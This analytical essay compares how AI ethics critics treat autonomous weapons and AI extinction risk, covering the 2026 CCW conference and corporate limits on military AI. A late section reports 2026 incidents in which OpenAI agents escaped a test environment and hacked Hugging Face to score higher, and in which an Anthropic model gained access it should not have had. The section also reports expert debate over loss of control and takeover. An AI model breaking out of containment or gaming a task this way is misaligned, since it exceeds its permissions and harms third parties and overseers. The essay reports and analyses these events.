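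Khlaaf knows the difference between the two kinds of system but considers it "pretty superficial in practice", because a person who, under pressure, approves whatever the software recommends adds almost nothing. She was describing how armies behave and did not argue against banning autonomous weapons. Suchman has supported limits on armed robots since 2010, but she worries most about profiling and guilt by association. Both positions are compatible with a ban, though a ban alone would not address all of either critic's concerns.

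There is a practical argument for a treaty that distinguishes between weapons nobody supervises and weapons whose strikes a person approves too quickly. Inspectors and courts need to know which weapons are illegal, and hasty approval is hard to prove. A ban on unsupervised weapons alone would be easier to write, but an army could comply by employing someone to press a button every few seconds. A requirement for meaningful human control is supposed to prevent that, although its supporters have never agreed on how much time or information an officer needs.

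Without waiting for an agreed standard, more than 200 other organisations, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, demanded that governments and technology companies immediately stop using AI in the military kill chain, according to Gadget Review. Taken literally, that would rule out software that only sorts satellite photographs. Few armies would agree to this, but the demand covers the systems that AI ethics critics have written about most since 2024.

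Khlaaf's views on weapons and on machines escaping control are closely connected. In her interview, she also objected to reports of AI agents "going rogue" in cyberattacks, and said that the companies had built and trained the models to carry out such attacks in testing. In her view, talking as if a machine has its own will lets companies avoid responsibility, and an army could use the same excuse after a bad strike. She wanted designers and deployers to be held responsible in both cases.

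Khlaaf went further when she said that AI "only does what we tell it to do". She also acknowledged that developers "might not be precise" when they specify a task, and safety researchers worry about this imprecision. Even if the company would be responsible, as Khlaaf insists, she could still be wrong about how much control it would have.

### Companies set their own limits

In early 2026, the Pentagon disputed a limit on autonomous weapons set by Anthropic, whose leaders have long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Anthropic let the American military use Claude for many purposes, but not for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted permission for every lawful use. The Pentagon argued that the law and the government, not a supplier, should decide how soldiers use a product. When Anthropic would not give way, the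 Pentagon blacklisted it, as Vision of Humanity describes.

Amodei's main argument about weapons was that the best models were not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. His position is close to Noel Sharkey's early proposal to ban them until they could obey the laws of war, and very different from the principle that a machine should never decide to kill someone. Amodei also fears what very capable AI might do, so people who take extinction scenarios seriously can still oppose autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's AI is too unreliable.

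Anthropic's refusal did not keep Claude out of the war, because Maven could still use it to help recommend targets as long as a person made the final decision. If Khlaaf is right about that final decision, the refusal made little difference to people in Iran. The organisations that Access Now and Amnesty brought together cited Claude's reported role in Maven and addressed their demand to companies as well as governments.

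Democracy Now!'s host asked Khlaaf about Anthropic giving up an earlier safety promise, though not about its refusal of autonomous weapons. Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI and before that on safety in nuclear, defence and aviation systems, criticised the whole industry in reply. She said AI companies had borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering but used it to ask whether their models are autonomous, have intentions or are conscious, instead of whether they are accurate and fit for their purpose, as an aviation engineer would.

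On weapons, that criticism applies less to Anthropic than she might expect, because Amodei's objection was about reliability. It applies more to the decision to allow targeting support. Khlaaf put the accuracy of some of these systems at 30 to 60% and said using them was not very different from attacking indiscriminately. She did not say which tests produced those figures, and an error in a translation is not the same as an error about whom to kill. But human oversight would not justify approving a system with such error rates, just as having a pilot on board would not justify approving an aircraft with them.

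In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build weapons, and in 2026 employees wrote to oppose its classified work for the military. They have a reason for concern that they did not have with Maven, because when a project is classified, most of the people who build the underlying model cannot find out what an army does with it, and neither can journalists.

A company can change its limits whenever its managers or customers change, as Google did. Campaigners have cited this as a reason for binding law. The Pentagon can also buy from a supplier with fewer objections.

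### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva for their seventh review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. Four days earlier, Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, asked whether it would be another missed opportunity. According to a United Nations transcript, the group of governmental experts had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work. The official presiding over a preparatory meeting said the group's work provided an important basis for the discussions. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down.

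Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a binding protocol. Under the main proposal, states would have negotiated one by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The convention (CCW) has 128 parties, so a binding treaty had broad support on either reading, but the CCW decides by consensus and one objection can block it.

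Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about voluntary guidelines. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The diplomats' account of other governments' positions in closed meetings is less certain than what Russia and the United States did openly. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol.

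Løvold describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the text mentioned a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the governments in favour had softened their position because they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

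In the final decision, states asked the expert group to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after that whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of FLI called it "an empty agreement", and Elke Schwarz, a professor of political theory in London, called it a "damp squib".

In the earlier mandate, reproduced in United Nations (2025), states told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The group now has to draft the instrument itself, which is a small advance. The instrument's legal status remains open, and Russia or the United States can still block it in 2028.

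Tegmark wants governments to act on extinction risk as well, but he and van Rooijen made almost the same complaint about the outcome. The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety advocates had not divided supporters of a weapons treaty in Geneva.

### The case against a treaty

Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia's argument about existing law is partly right, because indiscriminate attacks on civilians are already illegal whatever weapon an army uses.

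Most governments at the conference replied that states had not written those laws with automated targeting decisions in mind. The laws require a commander to take care but do not specify how much a person must know about a target before a machine attacks it. For that reason, the ICRC wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. It also seems odd to reject a written rule on the grounds that everyone already follows it, since the American commanders who promise that people will always make the final decision could accept a treaty requiring this without changing anything they say they do.

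Governments that oppose a ban may reasonably doubt that others would comply. Task & Purpose describes China and Russia as having no qualms about letting AI replace people in targeting decisions. From the outside, a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't. A government that expects its enemies to cheat has a serious reason to refuse a ban, and neither the campaigners nor the ICRC has an inspection method that would remove that concern. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the conference, so it was preparing for more autonomy while US diplomats asked for another five years of discussion.

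Løvold concludes that governments which want rules will now have to make them outside the CCW. After CCW talks produced only weak limits on anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of states agreed a full ban elsewhere the following year, without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons could begin the same way and rely on stigma to influence the countries that stayed out.

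The mine ban is a less encouraging precedent than when Toby Walsh cited it in 2015. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. They had given up a weapon that most generals considered replaceable. Ukraine and Russia are now building their armies around drones, and a government that expects jamming to cut the link between its pilots and their drones will find autonomy much harder to give up than mines.

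## Which explanation fits the record

Each explanation of the critics' position names a feature that is supposed to make them take a danger seriously. The explanation fails if they take seriously a danger that lacks the feature, or dismiss one that has it. Autonomous weapons and extinction differ in so many ways that comparing only those two cannot show which explanation is right. The table therefore also includes the use of AI to help make a biological weapon, and accidental escalation, in which automated forces on opposing sides react to each other until they have started or widened a war that nobody wanted.

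| Danger | Human deployer | Concrete mechanism | Military precedent | Possible without very capable AI | Critics' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, and may intend the harm | Strong, since the parts were on sale by 2015 | Similar weapons and treaties before 2007, disputed use since 2020 | Yes | They accept it, and some want a ban |
| AI-aided biological weapons | Yes, and intends the harm | Partial | Similar weapons and a treaty | No, the AI must add to what the attacker can already do | Khlaaf and colleagues call it hypothetical |
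| Accidental escalation | Yes, but does not intend the harm | Partial | False alarms in the Cold War | Yes | They accept it |
| Loss of control to a superintelligence | Yes, but does not intend the harm | Early steps shown in 2026, later ones not | None | No | They reject it |

The last column is based on only a few people. At least six have both dismissed extinction scenarios and backed a ban at some point: Joy Buolamwini, Noel Sharkey, Mark Bishop, Yann LeCun, Kate Crawford and, in 2015, Yoshua Bengio. The response to biological weapons comes from three other researchers, who did not ask for a ban. With so few people, loyalty to one side of a dispute could produce much the same pattern.

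Most of these opinions also come from interviews and short articles. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any scholarly work arguing against extinction warnings, so they reconstructed three arguments from the popular press. They say their versions may not match what any particular critic believes. One of the seven authors works for FLI, which has campaigned on extinction risk for years.

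### Human deployers

All four dangers involve somebody who chooses to use an AI system. A terrorist would choose to ask a model for help, a government would choose to put automated weapons on its border, and a company would choose to train and run the system that escaped. The presence of a deployer therefore cannot explain why critics accept some of these dangers and dismiss others. Biological weapons are the clearest case. Whoever made one would be fully to blame, yet Khlaaf and her two co-authors called AI-aided biological weapons hypothetical in 2024.

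Perhaps critics look for someone who intends the harm, like the warlords in the 2015 open letter. But they also accept the danger of accidental escalation, in which nobody wants a war. They can still blame a government for deploying weapons that start a war by accident, just as courts punish a drunk driver who chose to drive but did not intend to hit anyone. They could blame a reckless AI company on the same grounds, though, so this does not give them a reason to dismiss loss of control.

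Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, which they call the argument from human frailty. Its premise is that AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or credulity. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger, and people have good reasons to reduce them anyway. The conclusion is that few resources need to go to studying how a superintelligence might take over. One of their sources is Sharkey, who responded to the 2023 extinction statement by blaming many AI risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype".

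The philosophers accept that fixing human failings would prevent a lot of harm, but they reject the conclusion. Researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The philosophers also object that if "human failing" covers every decision somebody later regrets, then human failings cause all technological disasters, and the opening claim isn't specific to AI. They add that if a superintelligence did threaten humanity, people would probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

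The critics' search for a human deployer does help predict how they will describe a danger, but it is a much weaker guide to whether they will believe in it. Sharkey's remark and the accountability principle in "Stochastic Parrots" are both about whom to blame, and a person can insist on blaming the company whether they think the disaster is likely or absurd.

### A concrete mechanism

Critics could reasonably doubt extinction more than autonomous weapons just because its story has more uncertain steps. Suppose that an autonomous weapon will cause serious harm if two things happen, and that each has a probability of 0.9. Suppose that extinction requires six things, each with a probability of 0.8. These numbers are invented, and each is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Then:

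- weapons: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- extinction: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

Each step towards extinction is nearly as likely as each step towards the weapon, but the full extinction scenario is less than a third as likely. Someone could think each of its six steps is likely and still bet that they won't all happen.

The result depends heavily on how people divide the story into steps. In 2017 *Slaughterbots* relied on four forecasts as well as on existing components. At 0.8 each, those forecasts give 0.41, which is much closer to the example's figure for extinction than to its figure for the weapon. Earlier steps may also make later ones more likely, since a system that could deceive its makers and break out of their computers might find the rest easier. If the last three steps each had a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the extinction figure would rise from 0.26 to 0.44.

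There may also be more than one path to disaster. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish people misusing AI or having accidents with it, for instance with biological weapons, from AI systems pursuing their own goals against human interests. If three independent paths each have a 0.26 chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.74³, or about 0.60. With six such paths, the chance is higher than the weapon's 0.81.

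But paths to extinction are rarely independent. If several of them require a superintelligence, none of those can happen unless somebody builds one. A critic who gives that step a 1% probability will never put the combined probability of those paths above 1%, however many of them safety researchers describe. For people like LeCun and Buolamwini, the disagreement is mostly about that one step, rather than about long chains of reasoning as the six-step calculation suggests.

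A safety researcher could accept that extinction is less likely and reply that the stakes are larger. If the weapon would kill 100,000 people, a probability of 0.81 means 81,000 deaths on average. Extinction would kill about eight billion, so a probability of one in 100,000 gives roughly the same average. To reach that probability, each of the six steps would need only about a 15% chance.

Campaigners who warn about nuclear escalation already rely on this arithmetic. Aguirre cited estimates that put the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at 0.5% to 20%. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, the increase would cause between 500,000 and 150 million deaths on average. Few people dismiss the risk of nuclear war because these estimates vary so widely.

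Critics can answer, as Bender and Hanna did, that the probabilities for AI are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton agrees in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), although he has suggested 10 to 20% himself. If people multiply huge stakes by any probability they can think of, they will end up spending everything on whichever disaster is largest. That is a good reason to distrust a made-up probability of one in 100,000, but a weaker reason to ignore one that many informed people would put at several percent.

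Whether these critics take a scenario seriously does not depend closely on how many steps it requires. Bishop thinks a minor incident between robots on the Korean border could grow into a nuclear confrontation. For that to happen, two governments must deploy the robots, a mistake must occur and draw a response, and a series of leaders and officers must fail to stop the escalation. Bishop still finds this "alarmingly possible", so a critic can take a scenario seriously even if it lacks a short, checkable path to disaster.

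Partial demonstrations have not been enough to persuade these critics either. Researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system for finding new medicines could propose toxic molecules instead, as Swoboda and colleagues mention. That did not show that anyone could make or use a weapon, just as an armed quadcopter did not show that an army could massacre a city. Khlaaf and colleagues had seen one step of the biological scenario demonstrated and still called the scenario hypothetical.

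A team of sceptics at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to supply the detail that the extinction story lacked. One member wrote in Scientific American that they set out in detail how AI could kill every human being, excluding lesser catastrophes. They examined whether AI could do this, but not whether it would try. Many critics object to the idea that it would try. Bishop, for instance, does not think a machine could have any reason of its own to attack people, so a detailed account of how it might do so would not answer his objection.

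### Military precedent

"Precedent" can mean that similar weapons exist, that a law already covers them, or that someone has reported their use. Precedents of the first two kinds, such as mines, automatic ship guns and treaties against certain weapons, existed before Sharkey's first warning in 2007, so they could have influenced everyone in the campaign. The reports of use in Libya came after LeCun, Bengio and Crawford had given their support, so they could have influenced only Buolamwini, who did not rely on them.

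Early campaigners had examples of automatic weapons going wrong. Mind Hacks' *A war of algorithms* (2009) listed Israel, South Korea, the United States, Australia and South Africa as countries that had recently deployed or requested armed autonomous systems. It also mentioned nine South African soldiers who died in an accident with a robot cannon, which it attributed to a software error. The cannon had not picked them out as enemies, so their deaths are evidence that automated guns can malfunction, but little evidence about whether an army would let a machine hunt people.

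Governments built biological weapons and later banned them, but this strong precedent did not persuade Khlaaf and colleagues that AI-aided biological weapons deserved the attention they were getting. Precedent is therefore not enough to make critics concerned about a technology. It is not necessary either, because AI ethics critics worry about hiring software and predictive policing, which have no military history.

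A precedent can even make people less worried. Aguirre, for example, knows of nobody who wants the ban to cover automatic defences on ships. Yet he thinks much better anti-missile systems could be dangerous, since each nuclear power refrains from attacking partly because it cannot stop the other's missiles.

Precedent probably matters more to the choice of remedy. Someone who already fears these weapons can point to the blinding-laser protocol and ask the UN's arms control forum in Geneva for another one. That forum doesn't deal with biased hiring software, so people who fear it have to seek a different remedy.

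### Bishop's "artificial stupidity"

Low capability can matter in two ways. Some weapons may need little intelligence to do harm, such as a drone that only has to find people who match a description. A weapon's lack of intelligence may also cause harmful mistakes, such as shooting a shepherd or misreading an enemy's movements. Bishop makes the second argument in more detail than any other critic.

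In a television interview in December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that AI would redesign itself faster and faster until it superseded people. In a short reply, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Bishop wrote that Hawking was wrong about superintelligence but right that machines could threaten humanity's future, "as autonomous weapons, for instance".

#### Why he rejects superintelligence

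Bishop gives three reasons, which he develops in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. The first is that computers do not understand anything. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for arranging Chinese symbols. His answers convince a Chinese speaker that he knows the language, but the man has no idea what they mean. A computer also arranges symbols by rules, so on this view it does not understand them either.

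His second argument, "Dancing with Pixies", is his own and concerns consciousness. Over a limited period, anyone can match the physical states of an ordinary object, such as a cup of tea, to the states of a computer running a program on a particular input. If going through those states were enough to make the computer conscious, the tea would be conscious too. Bishop thinks we should reject the idea that the tea is conscious, and therefore also the idea that running a program makes a computer conscious.

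He takes the last argument from the physicist Roger Penrose. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules that can handle basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. Penrose claims that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so human insight must go beyond following rules. Bishop acknowledges that many people have attacked this argument. One common objection is that the mathematician would first have to know that the rules are consistent, which people often cannot know.

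Bishop concludes that there is a "humanity gap", meaning that a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone. In Bishop's view, a robot that cannot form goals will try to subjugate people only if an engineer programs it to.

These arguments give little reason to dismiss extinction scenarios. The man in Searle's story gives perfect answers, so a machine like him could plan an attack perfectly without understanding it. Consciousness does not matter either if an unconscious system can pursue an objective that somebody gave it. Of the three arguments, only the one about mathematical insight concerns what machines can do, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Bishop could reply that finding a proof is not the same as seeing why it is true. But then a machine without insight could still be better than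 people at mathematics, and perhaps at war.

He did not change his mind as AI improved. In 2020, after programs had beaten the best Go players and done very well at the video game StarCraft, he published a paper called *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*.

#### Why he fears escalation

The other half of Bishop's argument does not depend on this philosophy. His example is from April 2011, when two Amazon sellers were using programs that set prices in response to each other, and the programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology book about flies to $23,698,655.93.

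In a simplified case, one program always asks 1% less than its rival, while the rival always asks 25% more than the first. Each round then multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $23 million in the 62nd round. Both programs follow their rules correctly, and each rule would make sense against a human competitor.

Nobody has to buy the book, and the sellers can correct its price in the morning. Bishop worries that armed machines could escalate in the same way. In 2010 people still operated South Korea's armed border robots from a command centre, but he imagined North Korea deploying its own in response and both sides giving their robots more freedom. A small incursion might then lead to shots, which might provoke a larger response in a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state.

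The military analyst Paul Scharre, who criticised *Slaughterbots*, shares this concern. "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" he asked in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The interview also covers Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer showed five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm, and Scharre asks what happens when machines leave no time for a person to make that kind of judgment.

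Better AI might not solve this problem. Aguirre expects armies to let their weapons improvise so that enemies cannot predict them, which would also make the weapons harder for their own commanders to predict. Bishop expects escalation because the machines are stupid, but Aguirre thinks it will remain a danger even after they become more intelligent.

#### How well it fits

The low-capability explanation fits all four rows of the table. Critics accept the two dangers that can come from limited, unreliable machines, and dismiss the two that seem to need very capable ones. Khlaaf and colleagues say explicitly that the neural networks behind current models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning tasks unlike the examples they learned from. Someone who believes that will expect a model to make errors when it chooses targets, and will doubt that it can help invent a new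 weapon.

The fit is weaker than it looks. Saying that critics reject superintelligence because it would have to be very capable is close to saying that they do not believe in it. Only the biological weapons row tests the explanation independently, and it covers just one paper. LeCun and Bengio also signed a letter about weapons that worked well, so they cannot have signed because stupid machines make mistakes.

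Low capability alone does not make critics want a ban. Much of the software that AI ethics critics study is unreliable and harmful, yet they usually ask for rules, audits or an end to particular uses. People can also oppose autonomous weapons for reasons other than low capability. Robert Sparrow opposed them because he expected them to become more intelligent, although nothing he wrote in 2007 puts him among those who dismiss extinction scenarios.

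### A ready remedy

People may also find a danger easier to accept when they know what to do about it. In September 2026 a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that the researcher had not answered "the most essential question", what people should do. This is a fair criticism of a public warning, but it would be a poor reason to doubt the warning, since tuberculosis was just as deadly before doctors had a cure.

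The campaign against autonomous weapons offered a remedy from the start, and Buolamwini mentioned it when she compared the two dangers. But other dangers in the table have remedies too. A treaty already bans biological weapons, and FLI's pause letter proposed a remedy for loss of control. Critics still rejected the AI version of the biological weapons danger and rejected loss of control altogether, so an available remedy is not enough to make them accept a danger.

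Some technical sceptics do link their disbelief to a remedy, which is not to build the dangerous system. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker's short version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors gave a longer version in a 2023 essay, arguing that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would need them to supply its electricity and computer chips. They said it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that humanity would have many chances to stop before building one.

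Richards and his co-authors accepted that a superintelligence in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill a great many people. They wrote that if governments were building such autonomous systems, everyone should do all they could to stop them. They doubt extinction partly because people can refuse to give a superintelligence control of these weapons, so opposing the weapons is part of the same argument.

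The argument is consistent, but it relies on people using the checkpoints they have. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could get weapons by hacking and persuade people to give it whatever else it needed. They have more hope that people will stop before building one, but note that developers may not recognise a dangerous model in time and that no leading company joined the pause FLI requested in 2023. Governments have not done much better with autonomous weapons. If a ban is one of those checkpoints, it is still not in place after twelve years of talks in Geneva.

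### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a loss of control that had happened outside a story or an experiment. Critics who dismissed the risk in 2023 could still say that this had never happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual restrictions loosened. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the agents left an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material to help them score higher on the test.

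The known damage was small, and there had been earlier cases. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a model had gained access it should not have had. One of its researchers found out when the model sent an email. By December, the European Union was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

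#### A security failure

Heidy Khlaaf thinks most headlines were wrong about what happened. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026), she said that OpenAI had trained agents to attack systems, given them an impossible task and put them in an insecure environment with nobody watching, and that the agents then did what they had been trained to do. She said a nuclear plant would physically disconnect such a system from the internet. She repeated her complaint that the word "rogue" lets a company escape responsibility, and added that the word makes the product sound unstoppable.

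The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and in some they discussed sacrificing themselves for the group. Khlaaf was not surprised. Companies train agents to cooperate, she said, and the language resembled that of old hackers' forums, which may have been in the training data. She wanted investigators to examine the training data and rewards before anyone drew conclusions about intent.

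Other specialists agreed with parts of this. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at a task somebody gave it. Two other researchers in the article thought OpenAI should have isolated the test better.

#### A failure of control

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended. The company had wanted its models to solve a task, but not by attacking another firm. Hobbhahn told Booth that if people could not contain this model, they should worry about much more powerful ones.

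An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out before and that the company always tried to fix the gap, but that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Researchers cited in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) also doubted that better security alone would prevent similar incidents. Khlaaf had said that basic precautions would have prevented this one. Both could be right, since precautions that would stop today's models may not stop more capable ones later.

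Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that companies are responsible for their models even though they do not fully control them. This is the best answer to Khlaaf's complaint about blame. Safety researchers have always expected companies to be careless and include this in their usual extinction scenario, so showing that OpenAI was negligent does not show that the scenario is wrong.

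Khlaaf accepts much of it. Asked whether people could build AI in a way that led to a runaway catastrophe, she said yes and compared it to Chernobyl. She said it would happen "because we were negligent," not because the machines were intelligent. She wants government audits by inspectors the companies do not choose. She does not believe in an AI takeover, but she said that while at OpenAI she had proposed regulation as strict as the nuclear industry's, for the benefit of colleagues who did.

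At the other extreme, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf objected that METR had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs. There is also no agreed way to measure how close an incident comes to a takeover. The agents got into a company's computers, and people eventually stopped them. The incident did not show agents resisting a determined attempt to shut them down, supporting themselves for long without their makers' computers, or threatening anyone's life.

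#### The same standards for both dangers

The July incident makes loss of control look more like the dangers that critics accept. It had a deployer, who chose to run the test but did not intend the attack. Part of the mechanism has now occurred outside the laboratory, and forecasters had described it in advance. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that the research group Epoch AI had expected models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and test results. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, quotes a Hugging Face statement that the intrusion matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

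The July incident is also better documented than the first reported autonomous killing. OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirmed what happened in July, whereas nobody has confirmed that a Kargu drone chose and killed anyone in Libya. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and a weapon that works as designed kills people. But a critic who accepts the Libyan report as a sign of where weapons are heading should accept the July incident as the same kind of evidence about AI agents.

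The law is limited in both cases. Booth reports that California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI was not legally required to disclose its incident.

The last explanation fits the incident least well. The agents were good enough at hacking to surprise their makers, but nobody thinks they were superintelligent. A small loss of control therefore doesn't require superintelligence, and critics who worry about flawed, badly supervised machines have the same reason to worry about it as Khlaaf does. They can still doubt that it would ever lead to extinction.

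In September 2026 Khlaaf told Nature that AI's poor reliability in life-or-death settings worried her much more than warnings of human extinction, which she called "fear-mongering", according to the AI Now Institute. She also told CNN that scientific claims must be provable or disprovable. Nobody could test the whole extinction scenario, but people can test its parts. The prediction that an agent might leave a closed environment to reach its goal could have failed in July but did not. Campaigners' prediction that armies will stop asking a person to approve each attack can also be tested, and the clearest report that it has come true is still one developer's account from Ukraine.
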